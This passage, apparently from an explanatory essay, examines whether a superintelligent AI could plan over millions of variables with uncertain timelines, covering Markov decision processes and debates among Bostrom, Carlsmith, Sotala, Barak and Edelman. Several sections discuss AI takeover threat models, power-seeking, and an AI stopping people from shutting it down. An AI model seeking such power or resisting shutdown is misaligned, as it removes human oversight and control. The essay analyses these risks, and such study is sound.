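# Can a superintelligent agent plan over millions of variables with uncertain timelines? The limits on large-scale, long-range planning

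## What planning over many variables means

In artificial intelligence, planning means choosing actions by predicting their likely effects. Operations research, control theory and economics study the same problem, which arises wherever one choice affects later ones, as in routing freight, running a power grid or developing a drug. People and present-day machines handle large planning problems by simplifying them. It is an open question whether a superintelligent agent, one far more capable than people, would still have to simplify, or whether it could model millions of interacting variables and plan over them without knowing how long anything will take. Much of the disagreement comes from people using the same words for different things.

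### States, actions and policies

A state is a description of a system at one moment, and a state variable is one quantity in that description. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 2011) describes an office robot that fetches coffee, delivers mail and tidies a laboratory. Six variables describe its world: the robot's location (five possible places), the laboratory's tidiness (five levels), and four yes-or-no facts, such as whether mail is waiting. That makes 5 × 5 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 400 possible states. Each additional yes-or-no variable would double the number of states, and this growth causes most of the difficulty in planning over many variables.

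An action is something the agent does to change the state. Other events, such as mail arriving or somebody asking for coffee, happen regardless of what the agent does. To choose well, the agent needs a world model, which is whatever it uses to predict the results of its actions. The model has to cover outside events too, since what the robot finds in the mailroom depends on whether mail has arrived as well as on the robot's own movements.

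A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation. An agent that follows a fixed list of steps instead acts open-loop, while one that uses new observations to choose each action acts closed-loop. Boutilier and colleagues point out that a fixed list works as well as a policy if the agent knows the exact current state, predicts every effect of its actions perfectly and foresees every outside event. If the agent lacks any of that knowledge, the list can fail where a policy would have adjusted.

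The planning horizon is how far ahead the planner considers, measured in steps or time. The planner can set it longer or shorter than the period over which its forecasts are accurate, which depends on the world.

Researchers usually make an agent's goal precise with a utility function, which assigns a number to each possible course of events, with higher numbers for better ones. The agent then looks for the policy with the highest expected utility. In practice, researchers mostly build the utility by adding up rewards, one for each step. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, gives the name "reward hypothesis" to the underlying idea that everything people mean by goals and purposes comes down to maximising the expected sum of some reward. Some goals fit this hypothesis awkwardly, but it has proved useful in many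 problems.

### The Bellman equation

Together, these pieces form a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical model of planning. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) defines an MDP as a set of states, a set of actions, a function that gives the probability of each next state for each state and action, and a reward function. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the current state contains everything about the past that affects the future.

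Richard Bellman introduced the model in 1957, and the equation that solves it carries his name. In words: the value of a state is what the best available action earns now, plus the value of wherever that action leads, averaged over the possibilities and marked down a little because it comes later. In symbols:

V(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ]

Here s is the present state, a is an action, s′ is a possible next state, P is its probability, R is the reward, and γ (gamma) is the discount rate, a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards.

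An example in the same textbook chapter applies the equation to a robot that collects empty cans. The robot has two states, high battery and low battery. It can search for cans, wait for people to bring them, or, when its battery is low, recharge. The chapter leaves the quantities as letters, so the numbers here are illustrative. Waiting brings in 1 can per step. Searching on a high battery brings in 2, and half the time it leaves the battery low. Searching on a low battery brings in 2 cans half the time, and the battery stays low. The other half of the time the battery dies, and the robot loses 3 points for needing a rescue but ends with a full charge. Recharging earns nothing. In this example, γ is 0.9.

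If the best policy is to search when the battery is high and recharge when it is low, then V(low) = 0.9 × V(high) and V(high) = 2 + 0.9 × [0.5 × V(high) + 0.5 × V(low)]. Solving these equations gives V(high) ≈ 13.79 and V(low) ≈ 12.41. On a low battery, waiting for one step and then returning to the policy is worth 1 + 0.9 × 12.41 ≈ 12.17, and searching for one step is worth about 11.29. On a high battery, waiting for one step is worth about 13.41. Each alternative is worth less than following the policy from the same state, so the policy is the best one.

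When the battery is low, recharging earns nothing and waiting earns a can, so an agent that looked only one step ahead would wait forever, which is worth only 10. Planning further ahead raises the value to 12.41.

A planning problem has one Bellman equation for each state. Two equations are easy to solve, but backgammon has about 10^20 states, so it has about 10^20 equations. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* estimates that solving them would take thousands of years on the fastest computers of the day.

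### One million parcels

A network that carries one million parcels, each either delivered or not, has one million state variables and 2^1,000,000 possible states, or about 10^301,030. That number has 301,030 digits, compared with 21 for the number of backgammon states, and would fill about a hundred pages at 3,000 digits a page.

An agent can describe the network without writing an equation for each of those states, which no agent could do, however clever. A factored MDP specifies how each variable depends on a few others and leaves the full list of states implicit. *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* (2011) gives the example of a network of computers in which each machine's next condition depends on its present condition, one neighbour's condition, and the administrator's action. Each machine needs four probabilities per action, so a million machines would need four million,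 which fits easily on a laptop. A table listing every state against every possible next state would need 2^2,000,000 numbers per action. *Factored Value Iteration Converges* (2008) states the general result that when each variable depends on only a bounded number of others, the length of the description grows polynomially with the number of variables, while the number of states grows exponentially.

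Policies can also be short. "Load the oldest parcels first" covers all 10^301,030 states in five words. It may not be a good policy, and the best one may take a long time to find even when the problem has a short description. Still, we can infer little about how hard a planning problem is from the size of its state space alone.

### Four counts that "millions of variables" runs together

Somebody who talks about planning over millions of variables may have any of four numbers in mind.

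For the parcel network, the variables in the world include the parcels and every van, driver, road and storm that could delay one. There is no fixed total, because the number depends on how finely one describes things.

The agent's model also has its own variables. A dispatcher might track a million parcels separately, or keep only 200 depot totals. Boutilier and colleagues note that operations research analysts often build such simplified models by hand, leaving out features they judge irrelevant and defining new ones that summarise many states at once. This is called abstraction, and it involves a trade-off, because more detail usually improves predictions but also adds states to reason about.

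The agent's actions may affect even fewer variables. If the dispatcher runs one depot holding 5,000 parcels, it can affect 5,000 variables and can only observe the rest.

The goal may also depend on many variables or only a few. If the goal is to deliver as many parcels as possible, it depends on all million variables, but in a simple way, since the total is a sum with one term for each parcel. *Solving Factored MDPs with Hybrid State and Action Variables* (2011) uses the same kind of sum in its computer network example, where the natural measure of an administrator's success is the total number of machines running. If the goal is to get one box of vaccine to one hospital, it depends on a single variable.

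Even then the planner cannot look at that variable alone, because other things influence it. In the earlier example of a million networked computers, each computer depends on one neighbour. The condition of a single machine ten steps from now therefore depends on at most eleven machines today, which are itself and the ten up the line. For that goal and horizon, the planner needs to consider only those eleven. With denser connections, the number of relevant machines would grow much faster as the horizon lengthened.

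No agent could track every variable in the world, but a computer can easily hold a million variables in memory. Sceptics who make the first claim and enthusiasts who make the second are therefore not yet disagreeing.

### Unknown durations and unknown deadlines

"Uncertain timelines" also covers two different problems. In the first, the agent does not know how long its own steps will take. For example, a parcel may clear customs in two days or in nine. Boutilier and colleagues call a problem "indefinite-horizon" when the agent will reach its goal after a finite number of steps but cannot say in advance how many. In the second, the agent does not know how much time it has. The customer may cancel, or a competitor may take the contract, making the rest of the plan worthless.

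The discount rate offers a simple way to model the unknown deadline. One can read γ = 0.9 as a 10% chance, at every step, that the whole process stops. That 10% is a hazard rate, the chance that an event happens in a given unit of time if it has not happened yet. The process then lasts ten steps on average and has about a 12% chance of getting through twenty. A reward twenty steps away is therefore worth about an eighth as much as the same reward now, even to an agent that doesn't mind waiting.

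Timing also makes the state bigger. If the goal is to deliver parcels promptly, the agent must know how long each undelivered parcel has been waiting, as well as which parcels have been delivered. If it records each wait in whole days, from 0 to 29, each variable has 31 possible values instead of two. For the same number of parcels, the number of states grows from about 10^301,030 to about 10^1,491,362.

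### What "superintelligent" means here

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counts social skills, wisdom and creativity in science among those fields. The definition applies however the intellect is built, and the comparison is with individual people.

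*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), sets a higher standard, requiring an artificial superintelligence to outperform large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. Its example is a group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. The superintelligence should reliably do better, perhaps ten times faster. For planning, a group is a better comparison than an individual because organisations already make the largest plans, and a machine that could plan better than any one employee of a parcel company would not necessarily plan better than the whole company.

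Genewein and colleagues list advantages that would help such a system plan: faster reading and thinking, a much larger working memory, and the ability to make exact copies of itself that share what they learn. It would still fall short of AIXI, a theoretical ideal agent that earns the highest expected reward averaged over all computable environments, with simpler environments weighted more heavily. No computer can run AIXI. A superintelligence in the sense used here falls somewhere in the wide range between a very good organisation and AIXI.

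### What could stop it

The same report lists limits that would apply to any such system, including the speed of light and the time it takes to build things. For planning, it helps to sort them into limits on computation, information and control.

If the dispatcher knows everything about the network but still cannot find the best routes in the time available, the limit is computation. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of a person who knows exactly how a Rubik's cube works but cannot solve it. Computer scientists have proved that some planning problems are very hard in the worst case, though Genewein and colleagues add that approximate solutions often do well with far less computation.

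Suppose instead that the dispatcher has all the computing power it needs, but nobody has measured the crack in the bridge that will close a road on Thursday. The limit is then missing information, which more thinking can't supply. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* goes further and argues that in chaotic systems, where tiny differences grow quickly, some predictions are impossible at any level of intelligence.

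Or suppose the dispatcher knows that the bridge will close and has worked out that every good route crosses it, but has no way to keep it open. This is a limit of control. The limits interact, since a better planner might see the closure coming and ship early, but foresight alone doesn't give the dispatcher the means to prevent the closure.

There are three competing views on how much these limits matter. The first is that a superintelligence would outplan people at any scale, because the limits apply to people too. The essay *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that an argument from chaos that ruled out superhuman planners would also rule out human ones. The second view is that greater intelligence adds little to long plans. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue, in AI Impacts' summary, that skill helps where detailed prediction is possible, but that over long spans no one can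 do better than follow rules of thumb. The third view, which has its roots in the study of bounded rationality, is that good planners ignore most variables, and greater intelligence shows mainly in knowing which ones to keep.

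## The view that a superintelligence would outplan people at any scale

People who hold this view accept that every planner has limits, but they think a superintelligence's limits would be far above those of humans, so it would plan better than humans whether a problem had ten variables or ten million. Most of them write about the danger of losing control of advanced AI, and they care about planning because it brings power.

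### Planning as a source of power

In a chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom describes several "superpowers" that would be especially useful to an AI trying to take control of the world. One is strategizing, which would be useful "for achieving distant goals and overcoming opposition", according to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the chapter. Another is intelligence amplification, the ability to make itself more intelligent. An AI with a few strong skills could use them to build others, so an AI that began as a poor strategist could become a better one.

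Bostrom's claim covers more than planning. According to *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a reconstruction of the book's argument, he holds that a superintelligence would have both the cognitive and the physical means to control any resource on Earth. One can accept that it would have the cognitive means and still doubt that it would have the physical means.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares present the strongest version of this view in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their thesis, stated in the title, would not hold if people could reliably outplan a superintelligence.

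Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) describes the kind of planner such arguments are about. It is capable of what he calls agentic planning, meaning it uses a model of the world to make plans that further its objectives, and carries them out. It also has strategic awareness, meaning its model is broad and accurate enough to represent what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people. Such a system could work out, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, plans agentically but lacks strategic awareness, because its model covers only the Go board.

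Neither agentic planning nor strategic awareness requires superhuman ability. A person who books a flight to New York is planning agentically, and Carlsmith sets the standard for strategic awareness at roughly the human level. He adds a separate condition that the system must outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. A defender of the view therefore has to show that machines could plan, understand power, and surpass people at strategy.

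### The argument

None of these authors sets out the case in exactly this form, but it comes to the following:

1. Every planner faces limits on what it can compute, know and control.
2. Nothing shows that people are close to those limits.
3. To beat a rival, a planner needs better plans than the rival has, and they need not be the best plans possible.
4. Machines can think faster than people, remember more, copy themselves and work on many parts of a problem at once, so they can take more variables into account.
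5. A sufficiently advanced machine would therefore outplan people on problems of any size.

Carlsmith supports the second step by pointing to the limits of the brain, which has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts. Human thinking depends on the brain even when people work in groups and use technology. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a modern processor can complete about two billion cycles, roughly ten million times as many. Optical signals travel about a million times faster than nerve signals. These figures, which Carlsmith takes partly from Bostrom, compare components rather than whole thinkers, and a computer may need many cycles to do the work of one neuron firing. Still, evolution is unlikely to have produced the best planner that physics allows.

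The third step is easiest to see with money. Suppose the cheapest possible way to run a parcel network costs $100 million a year. The present operator spends $110 million, and a machine finds a way to do it for $108 million. The machine's plan is far from the best one, but the machine can still underbid the operator for every contract, even if someone proves that nobody could ever find the $100 million plan.

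Genewein and colleagues make a similar point about theoretical limits in general, and warn that negative results "may be quite vacuous" in practice. Perfect chess, for example, would require a search too large for even very advanced computers, but programs play extremely well without it. To show that a superintelligence could not do something useful, one would need a problem that is hard both to solve exactly and to approximate well. Genewein and colleagues think theorists know much less about such problems.

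They add that for many problems, the only way to learn how good an approximation can be, or how much computation it would take, may be to find it and run it. This should make both sides less confident. A sceptic cannot use a worst-case theorem to rule out good large-scale plans, but the theorem's weakness does not show that a machine would find them.

The fourth step applies to organisations too. Large companies have layers of managers partly because people read and talk slowly, so head office works from summaries. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee. In the parcel network, it could hear from every depot directly, while copies of it planned each region and shared what they learned. They say it remains an open question how much a group of near-identical AI systems would gain from working together, since human groups benefit from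 having members with different skills.

The number of extra variables this would allow depends on the planning method. If a planner checks every combination of yes-or-no variables, each extra variable doubles the work, so making the planner ten million times faster would let it handle only about 23 more (2^23 is about 8.4 million). If the work grows in proportion to the number of variables, the same speedup would let it handle ten million times as many. Genewein and colleagues note that brute-force search fails in nearly every realistic domain, and that progress has come from searching more efficiently. The fourth step therefore depends on problems having structure that a planner can exploit, as well as on faster hardware.

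### Evidence from human forecasters

Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* gives the most detailed defence of the second step. It answers people such as the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, who argues that uncertainty builds up as one looks further ahead until prediction becomes useless. Sotala's 2016 preprint quotes Lawrence as saying, "Further computational power doesn't help you in this instance, because uncertainty dominates." Lawrence concludes that any decision-maker's intelligence has a limit. Sotala accepts that prediction has limits, but replies that this does not mean that people are close to them.

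Much of his evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a contest run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which volunteers forecast world events, such as whether Greece would leave the European Union by a given date. At the end of the first year, the best of them, known as superforecasters, had an average error score of 0.25, while the other forecasters had 0.37. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who answers 50% to every question scores 0.5. A forecaster who always gave a 65% chance to the outcome that actually happened would score 0.25, and one who always gave it 57% would score 0.37.

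The superforecasters were also more accurate about events 300 days away than the others were about events 100 days away, although they had no special expertise in most of the subjects. Most people clearly predict less accurately than is possible.

Sotala thinks a machine could go further than people because people can keep little in mind at once. He cites the psychologist Gary Klein, who found that people's mental simulations tend to involve about three causes and six steps. Computer models can contain tens of thousands of variables. Even superforecasters seemed to combine their reasons by feel. One listed several considerations about Saudi oil production, then concluded that the answer "felt no-ish, 80%".

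An explicit model would also be easier to correct. Klein describes a professor who predicted the course of Poland's move to a market economy fairly well using only inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange. Unemployment rose more slowly than he expected because the government was more cautious about closing unproductive plants than it had promised. Sotala points out that in an explicit model, one could add the government's caution as a fourth variable and make a better forecast next time.

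This evidence supports the second step better than it supports the conclusion. The superforecasters were human, so their success doesn't show how much better a forecaster could be. Comparing a computer model with an unaided mind also overstates the gap, since people build and use such models. A superintelligence would have to outplan an organisation that already has good software. Sotala says that the size of an AI's advantage over a person or group is "unclear". In the preprint's abstract, he wrote that the limits of prediction did not seem to put much of a meaningful upper bound on AI, but he dropped that claim from the revised abstract.

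The contest also does not show that the superforecasters did better by tracking more variables. Sotala thinks they probably did not consider vastly more factors than other people, since some spent only a few hours a day on many questions. He finds this encouraging because it suggests that better prediction does not require an exponentially larger model. But it would also be true if their skill lay in picking the right few factors. A superintelligence could benefit from the same skill, but that would not show that it could plan over millions of variables.

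### From "below the limit" to "far ahead"

The hardest step to defend in this argument is the inference that, because people are below the limit, a machine would be far better than them at strategy.

Defenders often answer arguments from chaos by pointing out that they would rule out human planners too. To apply them only to a superintelligence, a sceptic has to add that people have already found nearly all the regularities worth finding, which is hard to believe while science is still making progress. Sotala notes in a preprint that weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until modern meteorology developed. Defenders add that a planner can sometimes control what it can't predict. A double pendulum swings chaotically, but shaking its pivot fast enough will hold it upright.

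This is a good answer to anyone who says that superhuman planning is impossible, but it doesn't show how much better a machine could plan than people. If nobody knows how many useful regularities remain, we have no more reason to assume there are many than to assume there are few.

How much a better planner can improve on people depends on how many of their failures are avoidable, as an invented example shows. Suppose a plan has twenty steps, all of which must succeed, and people get each step right 90% of the time. The whole plan then works about 12% of the time. If every failure is an avoidable mistake, a machine that gets each step right 99% of the time will succeed about 82% of the time, because the modest improvement at each step compounds over the whole plan. Now suppose that eight of the ten failures in every hundred attempts at a step come from events that nobody could foresee or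 prevent. Even a flawless planner would then get each step right only 92% of the time, and the whole plan would work about 19% of the time, which is better than people manage but still low.

The best reply is that a better planner would use a different plan. If it found a way to reach the goal in five steps, each with a 92% chance of success, it would succeed about 66% of the time. It might also notice a failed step early and try something else. This is probably what most defenders mean by strategy, and it is a real advantage. But whether a shorter route exists depends on the problem, not on the planner's intelligence.

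The number of attempts the planner gets also matters. Sotala cites the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who give poker and warfare as examples of activities where skill improves the odds but a lot of uncertainty remains. A poker player with a 55% chance of winning each hand will almost certainly win more than half of a thousand hands, but a state with the same advantage in a single decisive war still has a 45% chance of losing. A superintelligence with a small edge could therefore dominate parcel delivery, where it makes thousands of similar decisions a day, and still fail at a goal it can attempt only once.

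Defenders often argue that the gap would be large by pointing to the difference between people and chimpanzees. Sotala reports Yudkowsky's observation that the human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, which suggests that fairly small changes can produce very large differences in ability. Carlsmith finds the comparison suggestive but "far from airtight". He points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. A single uneducated human might do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. Much of people's power comes from culture and technology built up over generations, so it is hard to say how much a more intelligent newcomer would gain from intelligence alone. AI systems might build up their own culture much faster, but the argument would then have to account for the time this took.

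The most direct evidence against the view would be if forecasters and planners of increasing ability took on the same long-range problems and their results levelled off near those of the best human organisations. That would suggest that extra intelligence helps little. Barak and Edelman expect something like this for long plans. A theorem showing that no feasible method can improve much on existing plans for the kinds of problem people actually face would also count against the view. If instead the machines' lead grew as problems became larger and longer, the view would be much better supported. The long problems will be the slowest to test, since nobody can score a ten-year plan until ten years have passed.

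## The view that greater intelligence adds little to long plans

A superintelligence could be far ahead of people in most kinds of work and only slightly ahead in long-range strategy. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman make the fullest case for this in their 2022 essay *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*. They expect AI to surpass people at software engineering, hacking, marketing and parts of science, and they grant for the sake of argument that someone will build a system that can plan over years. But they doubt that such a system would do much better than people who use AI for shorter tasks. They consider this more likely than not and don't claim to have proved it.

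### Short-term and long-term goals

Barak and Edelman call a goal short-term if people can judge the result on its own merits as soon as they have it. Writing software that passes its tests is a short-term goal. So is designing a bridge that will stand for decades, because engineers can check the design before construction. Picking shares to earn the most by next week is also short-term. A long-term goal needs a strategy that nobody can assess with confidence until someone has carried it out, such as the strategy that will make a company worth the most in ten years.

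The essay puts engineers and scientists on the short-term side, and the heads of companies and countries on the long-term side. One reader objected in a comment that Richard Hamilton's programme for proving the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, was a long-term plan whose value became clear only when Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof. And many executives think mostly about the next quarter. So the distinction doesn't match occupations well, but there is still a real difference between work that people can check now and work that they can't.

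### The curve

The central argument depends on a curve that Barak and Edelman drew by hand. The curve shows how much skill a forecaster needs to predict about as well as anyone could, at each distance into the future. The skill required rises at first, because events further ahead are harder to work out. It falls beyond the prediction horizon, because there even the best forecaster can do no better than a simple rule of thumb.

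In the parcel network, anyone with a map can tell whether a van two streets away will arrive within ten minutes. Predicting how many parcels each depot will handle tomorrow is harder, and a good model will beat a guess. For a particular Tuesday six years from now, the best available forecast may be the average Tuesday's volume, adjusted for growth, which a clerk could calculate. Tetlock, who ran the forecasting contest that Sotala relies on, similarly advises forecasters to skip questions that are very easy or hopeless and work on those in between.

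Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson accept part of this argument. In AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), they compare three games. Almost everyone learns as a child to force a draw at tic-tac-toe, so a superintelligence could play it no better. Chess leaves plenty of room to play better than humans do. In pinball, the ball's path becomes unpredictable after a few bounces, so better planning would help little, and a machine could beat people only by reacting faster or by keeping the ball away from the most chaotic parts of the table.

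Heninger and Johnson think the curve should measure the benefit of being more intelligent, which does fall, rather than the skill needed for the best possible long-range forecast. That skill need not fall, because finding a good rule of thumb and knowing when to use it can be very difficult. This version is easier to defend but supports a weaker conclusion. AI Impacts thinks people with narrow AI are unlikely to be able to compete with a superintelligence, because people are bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable. The argument from chaos is a reason to expect a smaller gap between the two than one otherwise might, but not a gap close to zero.

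The ceilings are also hard to locate. AI Impacts argues that proving a system is chaotic would also show that intelligence has diminishing returns in it. But such proofs are difficult for messy systems with many variables, which include most of the systems people care about. Barak and Edelman instead suggest training AI models of different sizes in environments with varying amounts of noise and measuring how much of the larger models' lead remains.

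### Exponential knowledge and linear foresight

*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020), a paper from the FLAIRS conference on AI, quantifies one such limit. Its example is an object whose position changes every second by a simple rule: square the last position and subtract 1.9.

xₜ = xₜ₋₁² − 1.9

An object starts at 0.5 metres, moves to −1.65, then keeps jumping between −2 and 2 without repeating the pattern. Suppose a forecaster knows the rule for its motion exactly but mismeasures the starting position by one angstrom, a ten-billionth of a metre. After 49 seconds the forecast is wrong by more than half. Measuring a million times more accurately extends this to only 74 seconds. Even a measurement at the Planck length, about 10^25 times finer than an angstrom and the limit of what physics allows, would extend the original 49 seconds only 3.14 times. Each tenfold gain in accuracy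 adds about four seconds, so accuracy has to grow exponentially for the length of the forecast to grow linearly.

Those figures are about missing information, but the paper also tests whether more computation helps, using the chess program Stockfish. Stockfish played itself to produce 100 unfinished games, then chose a move in each after searches of different sizes. The test compared its choices with the three best moves from a search of 2^34 positions (about 17 billion), which took around four hours. Stockfish was as likely to find one of these moves after searching 2^23 positions as after searching 2^30, which is 128 times as many. Beyond about half a million positions, doubling the search changed its move only about 5% of the time.

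*Limits of the Technological Singularity* concludes that superintelligent machines may plan only marginally better than people. Its chess result is weak support, because Stockfish both chose the moves and set the standard for judging them. If Stockfish undervalued a brilliant move, the test would count that move as a mistake. The paper mentions that AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's self-taught chess program, beat Stockfish heavily. AlphaZero's advantage came from judging positions better while searching far fewer of them.

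Even a small advantage can be enough to win, as it was for the machine that could underbid the parcel operator. The paper estimates that a player who finds a better move 5% of the time, and never a worse one, will win 60–70% of games. It adds that a program able to predict the stock market five seconds further ahead than its rivals can dominate trading.

### Elections and persuasion

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply the idea of a ceiling to two skills that matter for gaining power. One is forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, where they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially if the people work in teams and use simple automated tools. They think much of the error in such forecasts comes from chance, and that good human forecasters are already near the limit. Sotala's evidence does not refute this,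 because it does not show how much better than superforecasters a forecaster could be. Forecasting contests can test their prediction within a few years, while most claims about long plans cannot be tested that soon.

They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. This is narrower than saying that AI can't be more persuasive than people, since most persuasion appeals to something the listener already wants. Barak and Edelman are also sceptical about manipulation, and point out that an adult's greater intelligence helps little in getting a toy away from a child. AI Impacts adds that chaos in the brain may prevent a superintelligence from simulating a person closely enough to test which words would work. But advertisers only need to know what works on average, not what a particular customer will do, and a machine could learn what works on average from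 millions of conversations.

### The AI adviser and the AI chief executive

Barak and Edelman imagine two ways for a company to use advanced AI. In the first, an AI adviser simulates the effects of a decision and explains its recommendation in terms of something people can measure. It might recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share. People make the decision and check the results. In the second, an AI chief executive follows a long-term strategy that has no short explanation and works only if the company sticks with it. Similarly, a chess program might sacrifice its queen because it has found an answer to every possible reply, and the full justification would be an enormous tree of moves. With a justification that large, the company's directors would have to trust the AI blindly.

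They see little evidence that strategies of the second kind would work outside games. An unforeseen event is more likely to ruin a plan that depends on a long chain of moves and countermoves. People can usually follow the reasons for a sturdier plan, even if they couldn't have found the plan themselves. Similarly, it took several scientific revolutions to discover quantum mechanics, but undergraduates now learn it. A company with an AI adviser could therefore get most of the benefit of superhuman planning without giving up control. This is the best argument in the essay because it doesn't require people to be good at long-range planning.

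Barak and Edelman argue that a long-term AI would have to compete against people with short-term AIs, rather than people on their own. To take control of the world, it would have to beat people who already had the help of superhuman AI engineers, analysts and security experts. Another reader of their essay replied that an AI needs to find only one elaborate strategy that works, whereas Barak and Edelman have to rule out all of them. Their essay doesn't do this, though an AI that had to find a rare exception would be much less dangerous than one that could outplan people at will.

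The essay also gives a reason why long-term planners would be hard to train. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and learns from the rewards that follow. Suppose it gets a reward only at the end of a task, and each step has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end. About six attempts in a thousand would get through 100 steps, but only about one in 28,500 would get through 200. A chess program can replay a position any number of times, but a company can't relaunch the same product a thousand times. The difficulty shrinks if the system can earn rewards along the way, or if it learns about long-term effects by reading about people's plans.

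### Swedish test scores

For evidence about people, Barak and Edelman use data from the Swedish army's entrance examinations, which economist Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues had matched to men's later occupations.

| Occupation | Average cognitive score (standard deviations above the mean) | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Medical doctors | 1.2 | 640 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
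| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |

Chief executives of large companies earned three times as much as doctors but had lower scores. The essay argues that if leadership depended mainly on quick reasoning, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scorers, about three standard deviations above the mean.

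The table shows that people can reach the top of a large organisation without exceptional test scores, but it leaves open whether higher scores would help them once they got there. Among the chief executives, average scores rise with the size of the company, from 0.4 to 0.85, as one would expect if intelligence helped with larger and more complicated organisations, or at least with getting the job.

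Companies also choose leaders for several qualities at once, and few people excel at all of them. Suppose success depends equally on five unrelated traits, including intelligence, and companies pick the person with the highest total out of every thousand. Those leaders would average only about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean in intelligence, even though each extra point of intelligence helped as much as the last. With about sixteen such traits, the average would fall to 0.85. The Swedish figures therefore suggest that intelligence is a small part of what companies select for, but they are compatible with steady returns to intelligence. AI Impacts makes a similar point about a trade-off between intelligence and charisma.

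Barak and Edelman reply that companies pay their chief executives so much that they would surely hire cleverer ones if it helped. This is hard to reconcile with their claims that nobody can judge a long-term strategy in advance and that people still disagree about whether Jack Welch, the former head of General Electric, was a success. If they are right about this, boards may not know which qualities to pay for. In the discussion after the essay, Edelman agreed that the comparison with chief executives might be the essay's weakest point. He added that even if more intelligence would help chief executives, they might get the same benefit from short-term AI.

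### Whether short successes add up

A planner may not need long-range forecasts to become powerful. Suppose two parcel companies start the same size, and one uses AI only for decisions whose results it can measure within three months. If those decisions let it grow 2% faster than its rival each quarter, it will be 2.2 times the rival's size after ten years, even if nobody there forecasts anything beyond the next quarter. Money, computing power and technical knowledge are useful for almost any later goal, so a planner can build them up before knowing what it will need them for.

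Barak and Edelman would answer that the rival can use the same short-term AI, in which case neither company pulls ahead. That depends on how much the people in charge slow each company down. An executive who checks every recommendation may fall behind a competitor who doesn't, but approving whatever the AI recommends effectively gives it control of the company. Checking would take little time if the company made a few large decisions a year, each with a short explanation. It would take far more if the AI's advantage came from thousands of small decisions a day, each sensible on its own, whose combined effect no one had time to examine.

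### The claim that complex systems cannot be modelled

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith go much further in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). They argue that the human brain and nervous system form a complex system, and that no one can create a mathematical model of such a system that would run on a computer. Complex systems have no fixed boundaries, behave differently in different contexts and keep developing new kinds of behaviour, so data about their past may not represent their future. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that machines will never match human intelligence, which would rule out a superintelligent planner.

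Even if a complete model of the brain is impossible, their conclusion does not follow. Chess programs beat every human player without modelling how the human brain works, and a machine might likewise plan well by some other method. A planner does not need a complete model of the society it acts in either, since people have built railways and run vaccination campaigns without one.

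## The view that good planners ignore most variables

The third view is that every good planner ignores most variables, and that a superintelligent one would too. People who run a vaccination campaign, for example, leave nearly all of society out of their plans. Any agent with finite time and memory has to choose what to think about. The difficulty of planning is therefore better measured by how many variables the agent has to consider to act well than by how many the world contains. The measure should also include the effort of finding out which variables those are.

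The view comes from the study of bounded rationality, which covers how agents with limited time, memory and computing power make decisions, and how they should.

### Satisficing

Economists traditionally described a decision-maker who knows the options, can rank every outcome and works out which option is best. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Herbert Simon objected that there was no evidence that people make such calculations in complicated situations. He proposed that people instead set an aspiration level, the least they would count as satisfactory, and take the first option that reaches it. This is called satisficing. Reva Brown's *Consideration of the origin of Herbert Simon's theory of "satisficing"* (2004) traces the idea to Simon's 1947 book *Administrative Behavior*.

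Simon's main example is the sale of a house. The seller receives offers one at a time and must accept or refuse each before the next arrives. The best possible rule is to accept an offer only if it exceeds what she can expect to get by waiting, but she needs to know the probability of every offer on every later day to apply it. A seller who doesn't know these probabilities can start with a high minimum, watch what people offer, and adjust it.

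She may lose very little by this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she gets one offer a day for ten days and has to take the last one if she has refused the rest. Each offer is equally likely to be any amount between $100,000 and $200,000. The best rule, which lowers her minimum every day, earns her $186,100 on average. Holding out for $180,000 until the last day earns $184,600, and any fixed minimum from $160,000 to $190,000 earns at least $177,000. Taking the first offer earns $150,000.

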